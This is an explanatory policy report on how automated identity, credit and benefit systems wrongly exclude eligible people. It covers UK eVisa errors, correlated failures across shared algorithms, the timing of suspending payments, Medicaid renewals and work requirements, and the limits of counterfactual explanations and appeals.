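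The court treated digital access as part of the constitutional right to life and liberty, and gave 20 directions to the government and regulators. The petitioners had challenged the design of the procedures, including those that blind people could not use (Simte, 2025, *Access Denied?*). The directions require banks and others to train their staff and display notices about alternative ways to complete the check (JurisHour, *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive Digital KYC For Acid Attack Survivors*). In August 2025 the central bank told the institutions it regulates that liveness checks must not exclude people with special needs. The ruling concerns disability, so it is less clear how much it helps a bricklayer with worn fingerprints.

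### Immigration status that exists only online

In the UK, a person can pass an identity check and still lose services because the record behind the check is wrong. Most of the physical cards that showed foreign residents' immigration status expired on 31 December 2024. The Home Office replaced them with the eVisa, an online record of a person's status and its conditions.

To prove the right to work, the resident logs into a UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI) account, generates a "share code" and gives it to the employer, who enters it on a government website. Landlords and others use similar codes. An employer can be fined up to £60,000 for each person it employs illegally, so it has a strong reason to turn away anyone whose code does not work, even someone who has lived in the country for decades. An error can also affect a bank account, benefits, free hospital care or a driving licence.

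Unlike a card, an eVisa can change from one use to the next. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*, the system works out a person's status afresh each time they need to prove it, by searching dozens of separate databases. An official change to someone's status can therefore take effect at once, but an eVisa can also work on Monday and fail on Friday, or go wrong again after a repair if one of the databases still holds an incorrect copy. In an article for the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, Narita quotes Shingai, a refugee whose eVisa failed three times in three different ways. Shingai now checks it every Sunday, and stayed in her job because she feared she might not be able to prove her right to take another.

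Some people who report problems to the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, cannot create an account or link their eVisa to it. Others can log in but find a wrong name, a missing photo or an expiry date that should have changed. The group's *eVisa Problems* (2026) quotes someone whose employer planned to dismiss them the next day unless they could show a new expiry date. The Home Office had passed the case to another department and could not say when the problem would be fixed. In other cases the eVisa is correct but airline staff refuse to accept a share code. Of 26 people who reported trouble proving their status to a carrier between April and June 2026, seven were refused boarding or missed their planned journey.

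The UK's eVisa system can also confuse two people. Nidia Webb, who had lived in the UK for eight years, was stranded in Spain in August 2026 because the Home Office had linked her status to her identical twin. She says officials called this a "known technical issue", according to VisasNews' *Woman stranded in Spain after UK eVisa mixes her up with twin*.

The Home Office says it has issued more than 10 million eVisas and that the vast majority of people use them without problems, which is probably true. The public made 116,011 enquiries about eVisas between April and October 2025, and 81,461 of them concerned real errors. Even if each error affected a different person, that is less than 1% of all eVisas in seven months. Some people with errors may not have reported them, however. Over the nine months from September 2025, the Home Office corrected 64,778 errors that people had reported through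 its online form, or about 7,200 a month.

How long an error lasts matters as much as how common it is. The Home Office aims to fix most eVisa problems within five working days and complex ones within 15. Two people who took it to court had problems that lasted six and nine months. One was a refugee who had survived trafficking, and her eVisa showed the name and birth date her traffickers had used. The other's eVisa wrongly said she could not claim public funds, so she had to live on limited asylum support for months, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office digital-only eVisa system could be ruled unlawful*.

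The claimants' lawyers argued that the Home Office had to accept some form of proof other than an eVisa in exceptional cases. The Administrative Court dismissed the claim in March 2026 in *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD*. The judge accepted that eVisa errors cause real hardship, but held that the regulations let the Home Office issue status only in electronic form, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether a backup was needed. The Home Office's plan to stabilise the system over 12 months also counted in its favour. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* quotes the judge's finding that the department fixed some eVisas only after people threatened or began legal action, and then relatively quickly. This suggests that many of the long delays were due more to a lack of attention than to technical difficulty.

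### When every lender uses the same score

An identity check is supposed to give the same result everywhere. Lenders have more reason to reach different decisions about the same person, because each judges risk for itself.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five refuse one good applicant in 100,000 (0.1^5). If they all use the same score and threshold, all five refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no lender could detect the difference from its own results.

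Actual credit markets fall between these extremes, because lenders set different thresholds and add information of their own. But even a partly shared process can shut many good applicants out of credit. If each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, 3 percentage points because of errors in a credit file they all use and 7 because of independent errors, then about 3,000 good applicants in 100,000 are refused by all five. If all the errors were independent, the figure would be about one. The shared errors therefore account for almost all the applicants whom every lender refuses.

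Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this idea into a measure:

homogenisation = observed share of people failed by every system ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

A value of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance would produce. In the example with one score, the value is 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000. The measure divides by the expected share because inaccurate systems often fail the same person by coincidence.

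They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. On three datasets used in fairness research, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, did not always make their failures overlap more. The overlap was greater when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model.

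Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analysed three years of results from commercial products already in use, sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three competing products on each of 11 datasets. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The expected shares below come from multiplying the three products' error rates.

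| Task (dataset) | Error rate of the best product | Expected share failed by all three | Observed share failed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging the tone of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Recognising spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In all four rows, at least half of the best product's errors were cases that both rivals also got wrong. Switching providers would therefore have helped at most half of the affected users.

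Improving the products also did little for the cases that all three companies got wrong. When a company improved its product, only about 10% of the cases it corrected were ones that both rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's system for judging reviews corrected 303 cases on one dataset, but at least one rival had already got each of them right.

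Some overlap could arise because certain cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for this, since cases that are hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, and people had no trouble with many of the examples that all three products got wrong. Human judgements are not independent either, and on a set of skin images, dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same images even more than the models did. None of these tests involved loans or benefits, so they show that errors in commercial machine learning overlap, but not how many people are wrongly refused by every lender.

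Elliot Kim and colleagues found similar overlap in a 2025 study of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that continues, agencies that buy document-checking tools from different vendors may still reject the same pay stubs.

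Competition between scores may also protect people less than it seems to. In July 2025 the US housing finance regulator said lenders could use VantageScore, a rival to the dominant FICO score, for mortgages they sell to the government-backed buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. VantageScore can assess some people whom the older FICO model could not. But both scores use files from the same three credit bureaus, so a stranger's debt recorded in someone's file by mistake can lower both.

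### What is wrong with being refused everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is not necessarily a moral wrong. A shop owner who hires for silly reasons may be foolish, but rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman are concerned about many organisations applying the same arbitrary rule, because this excludes the same people from a large part of life without a good reason. Their argument does not cover accurate refusals, such as when five lenders all reject a borrower who really cannot repay.

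Their argument explains why a small flaw in a widely used score can matter more than a large flaw in one lender's model. They therefore propose an unusual remedy, which is to add some randomness so that different organisations refuse different people. A lender would sometimes have to make a decision it considers worse, but this objection is weaker near the threshold, where a two-point difference in score does very little to predict who will repay.

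Sharing an algorithm can also harm the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that decision-makers can do worse overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. If two employers hiring from the same pool share a ranking, the one that picks later takes the next name on it, and any mistake in the ranking affects both. With its own ranking, the later employer would bring new information to the choice. The result applies where organisations compete for a limited number of people, so it describes hiring better than lending.

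A shared algorithm can also benefit some applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a market in which applicants compete for limited places, and found that a shared algorithm gets more applicants into their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of those who can send many applications, because extra applications no longer give them extra chances. Applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates are worse off.

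### Fallbacks, fraud and cost

A fallback is another way to get a service when the main system fails. It can help even if it is not very accurate, as long as its errors differ from those of the main system. Suppose four lenders share a score and wrongly refuse the same 10% of good applicants, while a fifth uses other information, such as rent payments, and makes errors independent of theirs. If the fifth also wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, only 1% are refused by all five. If it wrongly refuses 30%, 3% are refused by all five.

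The right fallback therefore depends on what has failed. A code sent by text message can replace a fingerprint only for someone who has a phone, and old people with worn fingerprints may be less likely to have a phone. Computer Weekly reports that the UK offers free help by phone or in person to people who struggle with the technology. This help gets them into their eVisa account but does not correct a wrong status in it. Home Office checks for employers and landlords have a similar weakness because they use the department's own records.

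A printed code would be enough to deal with failures of access. The government would put the person's photo and status in a digitally signed QR code, and a checker's phone could confirm offline that nobody had altered it. Aadhaar already has such codes. the3million (2025) has proposed a printable backup for the eVisa that works like a boarding pass, and a card for people who cannot use the online system. The Home Office has rejected QR codes because it wants every check to show a person's current status. A printed code could remain in use after officials had revoked someone's permission to stay, but the old plastic cards had the same weakness for years at a time, and making the code expire after 30 days would limit it. A code printed while the record was correct would also protect its holder if the record later became faulty.

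If the status was wrong from the start, a printout repeats the mistake, so the person needs a temporary letter from an official who has looked at the file. The two claimants asked the court for something similar.

The quickest fallback when a fingerprint check fails is to let shopkeepers vouch for customers they know. But in a ration system the shopkeeper is also the main suspect for fraud, and could record sales to people who never came. After reports of hunger among families without working Aadhaar links, India's food ministry told states in October 2017 to feed people whose authentication failed and write their names in an exception register. A dealer could abuse that register, so inspectors would need to call or visit some of the people listed and question any shop with an unusual number of exceptions. A village official who does not sell the grain could also approve the exceptions.

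There is good evidence that a fallback need not undo the gains against fraud. In an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, covering 19 million people, Muralidharan and colleagues studied biometric smartcards for pensions and a public employment scheme. The state kept paying many people the old way, including those without a card. Leakage in the employment scheme still fell significantly, and the researchers found no sign that people had lost access. These programmes differed from Jharkhand's food rations, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference in results.

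Cost is a fair objection to keeping a complete paper system alongside a digital one, but a fallback only has to serve the people for whom the digital system fails. Ending the UK's plastic cards had saved £28 million by December 2025, and the number of staff working on them fell from 320 to two, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Border inspector commends implementation of eVisas and ETAs*. If a temporary document cost £50 to check and issue, providing one for each of the 81,461 confirmed eVisa errors would cost about £4 million. Applications from people who didn't need one would add to that cost.

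Until April 2026, people who had lost a service because their recorded immigration status was wrong could download a form and return it by post or email. The Home Office then replaced this form, one of its remaining offline routes, with an online one, according to Free Movement's *Ask the Home Office to check your immigration status is correct* (2026).

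## How a flag becomes a stopped service

A flag does harm only when an agency acts on it. If two agencies with equally accurate software flag the same family, one can stop the family's payments that day while the other sends a letter and waits a month.

### From the flag to the stopped payment

The default action is what the agency does next if nobody intervenes, such as suspending a payment or opening an enquiry. At some point the agency sends a notice. A useful notice includes what the agency believes about the person, what evidence would change the decision, and the deadline for sending it. A person who is told that the agency has no record of their March earnings can send a March payslip, but they might not realise they have to do anything if they are told only that new rules "may" affect them.

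The time needed to respond also depends on the kind of evidence required. A payslip takes a minute to photograph, but a form may have to wait for a doctor or an employer to sign it. People can therefore have less time than the deadline suggests. If a person has 30 days from the date on the letter, the letter takes a week to arrive and the doctor takes two weeks to sign the form, nine days are left for everything else.

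Many agencies end the service when someone does not reply to a letter, treating the silence as a failure to prove eligibility. This is called a procedural termination. Some people do not reply because they know they no longer qualify. Others have moved, are in hospital or did not understand the letter. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 900 are eligible. If 15% of the eligible people and 75% of the ineligible people do not reply, the agency removes 135 eligible people and 75 ineligible ones. Nearly two-thirds of the people removed are eligible, even though ineligible people are five times as likely not to reply.

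The last step is reinstatement. Some agencies accept a missing document late and pay for the missed period, while others make the person submit a new application.

### When to stop paying

An agency can stop payments before it makes enquiries, stop them after an enquiry finds the person ineligible, or keep paying until any appeal is decided. To compare these defaults, suppose software flags 1,000 people who each get $200 a week, and half of them are eligible. An enquiry takes four weeks, and an appeal takes eight more. Enquiries wrongly find 50 of the eligible people ineligible, and all 50 appeal and win. Another 100 people, who are ineligible, appeal and lose.

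| Default | Money that eligible people go without for a time | Money that ineligible people receive | Who carries the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop first, ask later | $480,000 | None | The claimant |
| Ask first, stop later | $80,000 | $400,000 | The agency during the enquiry, the claimant during the appeal |
| Keep paying through the appeal | None | $560,000 | The agency |

Stopping a benefit before asking the claimant prevents the most improper payments. But the agency keeps the money during the enquiry, so it has little financial reason to hurry. Asking first can also be cheap. At the one-child rate, four more weeks of child benefit for the roughly 9,300 ineligible families in HMRC's first rollout would have cost about £1 million, compared with estimated savings of £60 million.

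Stopping payment before investigating is easiest to justify when the agency could never recover the money, as with a new claim in a stolen name. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, when states were paying new claims quickly. Someone who has received a benefit for years at a known address is a much smaller risk, though a poor household may be unable to repay what it owes.

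Continuing payments during an appeal is harder to justify on cost alone. In the example, it costs the agency $160,000 more than asking first, and spares eligible people a temporary loss of $80,000. It may still be worthwhile, because losing a month's payment harms a poor household more than losing the same amount harms a government.

In this example, a mother earns $300 a week and gets $200 a week in benefits. She spends $160 a week on food and travel, pays $250 in bills in week 2, and owes $1,060 in rent at the end of week 4. She starts with $100, and the agency suspends her benefits for four weeks.

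| End of week | Money left with the benefit | Money left without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $440 | $240 |
| 2 | $530 | $130 |
| 3 | $870 | $270 |
| 4 | $150 | −$650 |

She can pay for everything until the rent is due, when she is $650 short. If she borrows that amount with a two-week payday loan at a typical US charge of $15 per $100, she pays $97.50 for it. The agency then decides in her favour and sends the missing $800 before the loan is due, but does not reimburse the charge. She normally has $50 to spare every four weeks, so she needs about eight weeks to make up for the agency's mistake. If the back payment is late, she may have to renew the loan and pay the charge again.

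### How Medicaid renewals work

Medicaid pays for care instead of giving people money, so a wrongful denial often means a cancelled appointment or an unpaid hospital bill. Federal rules require a state to first try to renew each person's coverage using data it already has, such as wage records. If the data are not enough, the state must generally send the person a form and allow at least 30 days to return it. It must usually give at least 10 days' notice before ending coverage.

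Since 1970, Americans on cash welfare have had a constitutional right to a hearing before their aid stops. People who request a hearing before their health cover ends can generally keep it until the decision. But if they lose, the state may try to recover the cost of the care they received while waiting, which could deter some people with good cases from asking. Someone who loses cover for not returning the form can still send it within 90 days without a new application.

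With automatic renewal, people who do nothing keep their cover if the data show that they qualify, so a lost letter does no harm. States can renew more people this way by reusing information from other programmes. According to the *EER Survey Event Transcript* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research group, 15 states have chosen to redetermine Medicaid eligibility using the income figures they hold for food aid.

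States used these procedures on the largest scale after the pandemic. From March 2020, states received extra federal money if they kept nearly everyone on Medicaid, and enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme grew from about 71 million to 94 million. States could start removing people again in April 2023. By September 2024 they had renewed cover for more than 56 million people and removed more than 25 million, according to KFF's count. About 69% of the removals were procedural, so around 17 million people lost cover without a finding that they were ineligible.

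Some of those removals came from a software fault that federal officials identified in August 2023. Suppose a mother and son live on an income of 160% of the federal poverty line. Many states cover adults only up to 138%, but most cover children up to at least 200%, so the wage data that disqualify the mother also show that her son qualifies. The state should renew him automatically and send a form only for her. In many states, the software instead assessed the household as a unit, sent one form for both, and removed both if nobody returned it. The mother might well have ignored the form because she knew she earned too much.

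Some states had the right data and income limits, but their software applied them to the wrong unit. Federal officials told every state to check its system. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia reported the fault, and about 500,000 people, many of them children, regained their cover.

### The new work requirements

The 2025 law adds another condition people must prove they meet. From January 2027, many adults aged 19 to 64 must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. They can also combine activities or qualify through their income. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that the rule could apply to roughly 18.5 million adults. State computer systems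 will do much of the checking, many of which were built by contractors and have wrongly ended people's benefits in the past.

Income is the easiest condition to check automatically. The threshold is $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Software can check a wage record for $580 without a record of hours, so someone earning $15 an hour passes after 39 hours. But a woman who works 50 hours at $10 and volunteers for another 30 has only $500 in her wage record. Her 80 hours meet the requirement, but she may have to get a letter from the place where she volunteers.

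Exemptions vary in the same way. The law exempts parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women, medically frail people and some carers, among others. A state may already know a child's age, but it probably has no record that a man looks after his disabled father. Medical claims can show that someone is seriously ill, but a new applicant may not have any. For 2027, people can tell the state that they are too ill to work without proving it. From 2028, federal rules would require proof, and more than two dozen states have sued to block them.

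Some people will lose coverage without anyone making an error, because they do not meet the requirement. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the rule, gives a hypothetical example in *Falling Through the Cracks*. Daniel loses his job in June and applies for Medicaid in August. He has to show that he met the requirement in July, but looking for work generally does not count.

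### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska began applying the Medicaid work requirement to new applicants on 1 May 2026 and to renewals from July, well before the national deadline. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, says in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the state can confirm about 74% of members from income and health data without asking them for anything. For illness, its software looks for both a diagnosis and a sign of severity, such as a hospital stay or a wheelchair order.

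If the 74% holds for all of the roughly 70,000 adults subject to the rule, about 18,000 will have to send documents at each twice-yearly check. Nebraska may be unusually well placed because it runs its own eligibility system. Among the 18.5 million adults nationally, each percentage point that state systems cannot verify adds 185,000 people who must send documents.

Nebraska calls the rollout of its Medicaid work requirement very successful, reporting that 93% of existing members kept their cover and that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or did not have to, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). But *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), from Georgetown CCF, a university centre critical of the policy, found that 92% of those who lost cover at renewal had failed to provide requested information. If the 93% and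 92% figures describe the same group, about seven in every 100 people lost cover, more than six of them because of missing information.

By the end of September, at least 1,090 people had lost cover or been unable to get it. Another 4,434 applicants did not get cover and were counted under "any other reason", a category the state had not explained. Some of them may also have had trouble with the paperwork.

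The same data show that Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the activity requirement. Of these, 97% qualified by meeting the income threshold, and only about 70 qualified in any other way. Very few people may rely on volunteering, study or low-paid hours, or, more worryingly, few of those who do may be able to prove it.

Eli McCreary of Omaha had recently been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital called to say he was no longer insured and would have to pay for his appointments himself, he told reporters. A call centre told him he had not met the work requirement. McCreary, who also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, cancelled a scan and lost the month he had spent waiting to see a specialist. The published account does not establish why the state's checks missed his illness, but a rule that looks for hospital stays could miss people in the first weeks after a diagnosis.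 Restoring their cover later may pay the bills but does not undo delays to their care.

Gonshorowski regards appeals as the best test of whether the state is removing the wrong people. Many appeals would be a bad sign, but few appeals would offer only limited reassurance, because someone who did not understand the first letter may not understand how to appeal either. Staff review each denial several times before sending it, which can catch an overlooked wage record but not a document that the person never sent. Outsiders will struggle to spot a problem quickly because public figures on this group run six months late, according to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*.

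### Why eligible people do not reply

*Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, divides the burden of dealing with an agency into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a rule exists and whether it applies. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, documents and phone calls. Psychological costs include the stress of possibly losing a service and the shame of having to prove one deserves it.

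Nebraska's rollout of Medicaid work requirements involved all of these burdens. The state sent more than 75,000 letters, along with texts, emails and advertisements, but the head of the state's health centre association said the notices left many people unsure whether the rules applied to them. Tradeoffs cites a survey in which 55% of Medicaid recipients were completely unaware of the requirements. Some Nebraskans waited up to 90 minutes on the state's phone line (Bamer, 2026, *Health advocates raise alarms about Nebraska’s ‘rushed’ implementation of Medicaid work requirements*), which is too long for a worker with prepaid minutes and a half-hour lunch break.

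Many economists have seen a possible benefit in such burdens, because people who don't much need the help may not bother to claim it, which leaves more for those who do. This sometimes works. Vivi Alatas and colleagues found in a later Indonesian experiment, published in 2016, that making households apply for a cash programme in person directed the money to poorer people than automatic screening did. Making them travel further to apply did not improve the results.

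The theory fails when the people who most need a service also find it hardest to apply. Illness, poverty and old age increase the need for help, and Julian Christensen and colleagues argued in 2020 that they also reduce the attention and memory that paperwork requires. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16%, and by more among people with little education. An exemption for sick people has the same problem if they have to prove their illness while they are sick.

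### How many of the people removed were ineligible

Agencies still need checks, because people's incomes rise, they move to other states and they get insurance through new jobs. States often pay private health plans a monthly fee for each Medicaid member, so a state can keep paying for someone who has left, even if that person never sees a doctor. In July 2025 CMS reported that 2.8 million people had been enrolled in 2024 in Medicaid or its children's programme in more than one state, or in one of these programmes and a subsidised private plan at the same time. Without a deadline for replying, an ineligible person could keep a benefit indefinitely by ignoring letters.

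Supporters of the work rule also think it requires very little. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "common sense" in remarks quoted by Good Morning America, and doubted that 20 hours a week was too cumbersome for young men who can work. This is a reasonable argument about people who could work and choose not to, but it doesn't address people who already work and lose cover because they can't prove it.

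The Medicaid renewals after the pandemic give a rough idea of how many removals were correct. States found that about 31% of the people they removed were ineligible, and never determined whether the rest were eligible. In a 2024 KFF survey of adults who had lost Medicaid in the renewals, 47% had it again, 28% had other insurance and 23% were uninsured. Some of those who returned may have become ineligible and then qualified again, and some of the uninsured may have been eligible all along. Before the renewals, the federal health department had projected that 6.8 million (45%) of the 15 million people it expected to lose cover would still be eligible. States therefore probably removed millions of eligible people as well as millions of ineligible ones.

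The balance looks worse for work requirements. Arkansas tried one in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost Medicaid before a court stopped it. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed the age group the rule first covered. They found no increase in employment, and more than 95% of the people the rule targeted seemed to already meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption. In Nebraska, about 65% of the childless adults who could be subject to the new rule already work 80 hours a month or attend school, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, and many of the others probably qualify for an exemption. When so few people fail the requirement itself, even a modest rate of lost paperwork can account for most removals.

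States can now measure this before anyone loses cover for failing the work requirement. On 13 November 2026, CMS offered to let them delay enforcement until after 30 June 2027. A state that accepts still has to check whether people meet the requirement, but it does not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. People can still lose cover for other reasons, such as not returning an income form. The state could list everyone it would have removed, contact a random sample, and find out how many were working or exempt.

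States have until 11 December to decide whether to take extra time before starting the new Medicaid work requirements. About a dozen have said they will, but Iowa planned to go ahead on 1 December, according to *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (Mulvihill, 2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the Medicaid changes, though President Trump could veto a repeal.

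## Explanations, access to records and appeals

People who lose a service by mistake usually have to prove the mistake themselves, using information that someone else holds. They need to know what data and what rule or score the agency used, and where the data came from. They also need to reach someone with the power to change the result.

People with a good case can still lose if the explanation, their access to records or the appeal process is inadequate. Tina Pearson could not get the false record of her trip to Spain corrected without knowing that it came from the Home Office. People who received Robodebt notices were not helped by checking their recorded income, because the fault was in the rule used to calculate the debts.

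### A useless notice and a usable one

Suppose Leila earns £1,150 a month and gets £420 a month in housing support, which is open to people with incomes up to £1,600. In May her employer's payroll software reports her pay twice. The council records her income as £2,300 and decides to stop the support. It could send her either of these notices.

| | Useless notice | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Your award has changed after a review." | Your £420 a month will stop on 1 July. |
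| Data | "Information we hold about you" | Income of £2,300 in May |
| Source | None given | Two payroll reports of £1,150 from your employer, dated 28 and 29 May |
| Rule | "You no longer meet the conditions." | The limit is £1,600 a month. |
| Evidence that would help | "Contact us with any questions." | A May payslip or bank statement, by 30 June |
| Who can change it | "You may have a right of appeal." | An appeals officer who can restore the payment, then an independent tribunal |

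Leila would recognise the duplicate at once from the usable notice. With the useless one, she might think the problem was her rent or household, and could miss the deadline while collecting the wrong documents. The council already has all the facts in the right-hand column, so printing them would cost little.

### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means arguing that a past decision was wrong and should be revoked, as Leila would do by showing that the second payroll report is a duplicate. Recourse would mean changing her circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. If her employer kept reporting her pay twice, she could get under the limit by cutting her real pay to £800 a month, but she would lose £350 in wages to regain support she was entitled to all along.

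Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the decision was right and the organisation's advice is honest. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the organisation may prefer not to find. Advice about recourse should concern something the person can change, such as savings, but evidence of discrimination often concerns something they can't, such as race or age. To contest a decision, Huang and Grote require only information showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, though getting the decision overturned may take more.

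### Counterfactual explanations

When a decision comes from a complicated model, even an honest organisation may struggle to explain it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have produced a different result. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. The lender can find the higher figure by rerunning the model with different inputs, and can give this explanation without disclosing how the model works.

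Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600, and calculates the score from income and debts in thousands of pounds:

score = 250 + 15 × income − 5 × debts

An applicant with a recorded income of £28,000 and recorded debts of £20,000 scores 250 + 420 − 100 = 570. She needs 30 more points, which she could get with £2,000 more income or £6,000 less debt. The lender writes, "You would have been approved with £2,000 more income."

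That sentence accurately describes the software even if the records about her are wrong. Three applicants with the same records would all get the same letter.

| Applicant's real situation | Real income | Real debts | Score on the real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are right | £28,000 | £20,000 | 570 (refused) |
| The lender has an old salary | £31,000 | £20,000 | 615 (approved) |
| A repaid loan is still listed | £28,000 | £12,000 | 610 (approved) |

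The applicant with the old salary on file may conclude that she needs £33,000, even though her real income is already high enough. The lender could prevent this by including the recorded income in the letter, as in the example from Wachter and colleagues. But that would not help the applicant whose repaid loan is still listed, because it doesn't mention debts. She might take on extra shifts instead of getting the record corrected.

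Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people find wrong data, because an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and a counterfactual identifies one that mattered. Huang and Grote reply that any item could be wrong, so there is no guarantee that the explanation will concern the incorrect one. They think it is easier to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. This seems right for a lender that uses a dozen facts, but one that uses hundreds could list the recorded values that most affected the score.

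The lender also chooses which counterfactual to send. It could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped, but omit that a different age would have helped too. Checking for this is laborious because the model's decision might change only when several characteristics are changed together. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test (2^10 − 1).

### When nothing a person can do would help

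Some people have no recourse because the model would refuse them whatever they changed. This is called a fixed prediction. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a lender that knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Applicants can't undo a past application or get younger. In the paper's made-up data on 150 people, 42 are 60 or over and have applied before, and 27 of those 42 did not repay. Most people in every other group did repay. The most accurate model therefore refuses all 42 and approves everyone else, so the 15 who would have repaid can never get a loan.

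Kothari and colleagues detect fixed predictions in three steps:

1. Write down which changes are possible. Age cannot fall, for example, and adding two years to an account's history also adds two years to its owner's age.
2. List every combination of facts the person could reach through those changes, called the reachable set.
3. Run the model on each combination. If it refuses them all, the prediction is fixed. If it approves any of them, the person has some recourse.

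If the list is incomplete and contains no approval, the test is inconclusive. An auditor needs to be able to run the model but not to see inside it.

They tried this on three consumer credit datasets, using a simple formula (logistic regression) and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of refused applicants who had no recourse.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
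|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

XGBoost and random forest were about equally accurate on the home equity data, so a lender could choose XGBoost to leave fewer people stuck. But random forest was by far the best on the Give Me Credit data, so lenders have to test their own models.

Kothari and colleagues also tested DiCE, an existing tool that generates counterfactual explanations. It gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the home equity applicants whom an XGBoost model refused. Such advice might tell someone to lengthen their credit history without getting older. DiCE found no advice for another 21.1%, although they did have a way to get approved.

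The method checks only limits that apply to everyone, so it understates how many people have no realistic way to change the decision. A single parent may have no way to earn another £10,000, even though the model would approve her if she did. The method also works only with features that have a limited set of values, so the researchers had to group continuous ones such as income into bands.

Later work extends the approach. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) rates each fact from 0 to 1 by how often changing it alone would win approval, so that a lender can avoid suggesting changes that wouldn't help. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) searches for groups in which no one has recourse, because checking applicants one at a time can miss them.

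People with a fixed prediction can still contest it. The 15 good borrowers in the example cannot change their age or history, but they could show the lender information the model left out, such as years of rent paid on time.

### What would justify overturning a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanations cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. For example, an explanation might show a refused applicant that the lender would have approved someone almost identical. At least one of the two decisions may be a mistake, but perhaps the lender should have refused both applicants. The paper proves similar results for two other common kinds of explanation, and identifies three kinds of evidence that can do more to show that a decision was wrong.

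The simplest ground for appeal is a wrong record. If an applicant proves that her debts are £12,000 and the model approves her at that figure, the lender has no good reason to refuse her unless it doubts its own model.

Evidence that the system did not use, such as Mary Louis's housing voucher, can also overturn a decision. A student flagged by software for cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay. The organisation then has to judge how much this evidence matters, because the model has no input for it.

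The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 20 models on the same data, changing only arbitrary settings, and 12 refuse an applicant while 8 approve her. Either 8 or 12 of the models are wrong about her, so if the lender picks one at random, it has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

Disagreement between models seems a much weaker ground for appeal than a wrong record, because it shows that the case was close, and any threshold produces close cases. A lender that approved everyone on whom its models disagreed would in effect lower its threshold. Such disagreement also has little bearing on benefits whose rules depend on facts instead of predictions.

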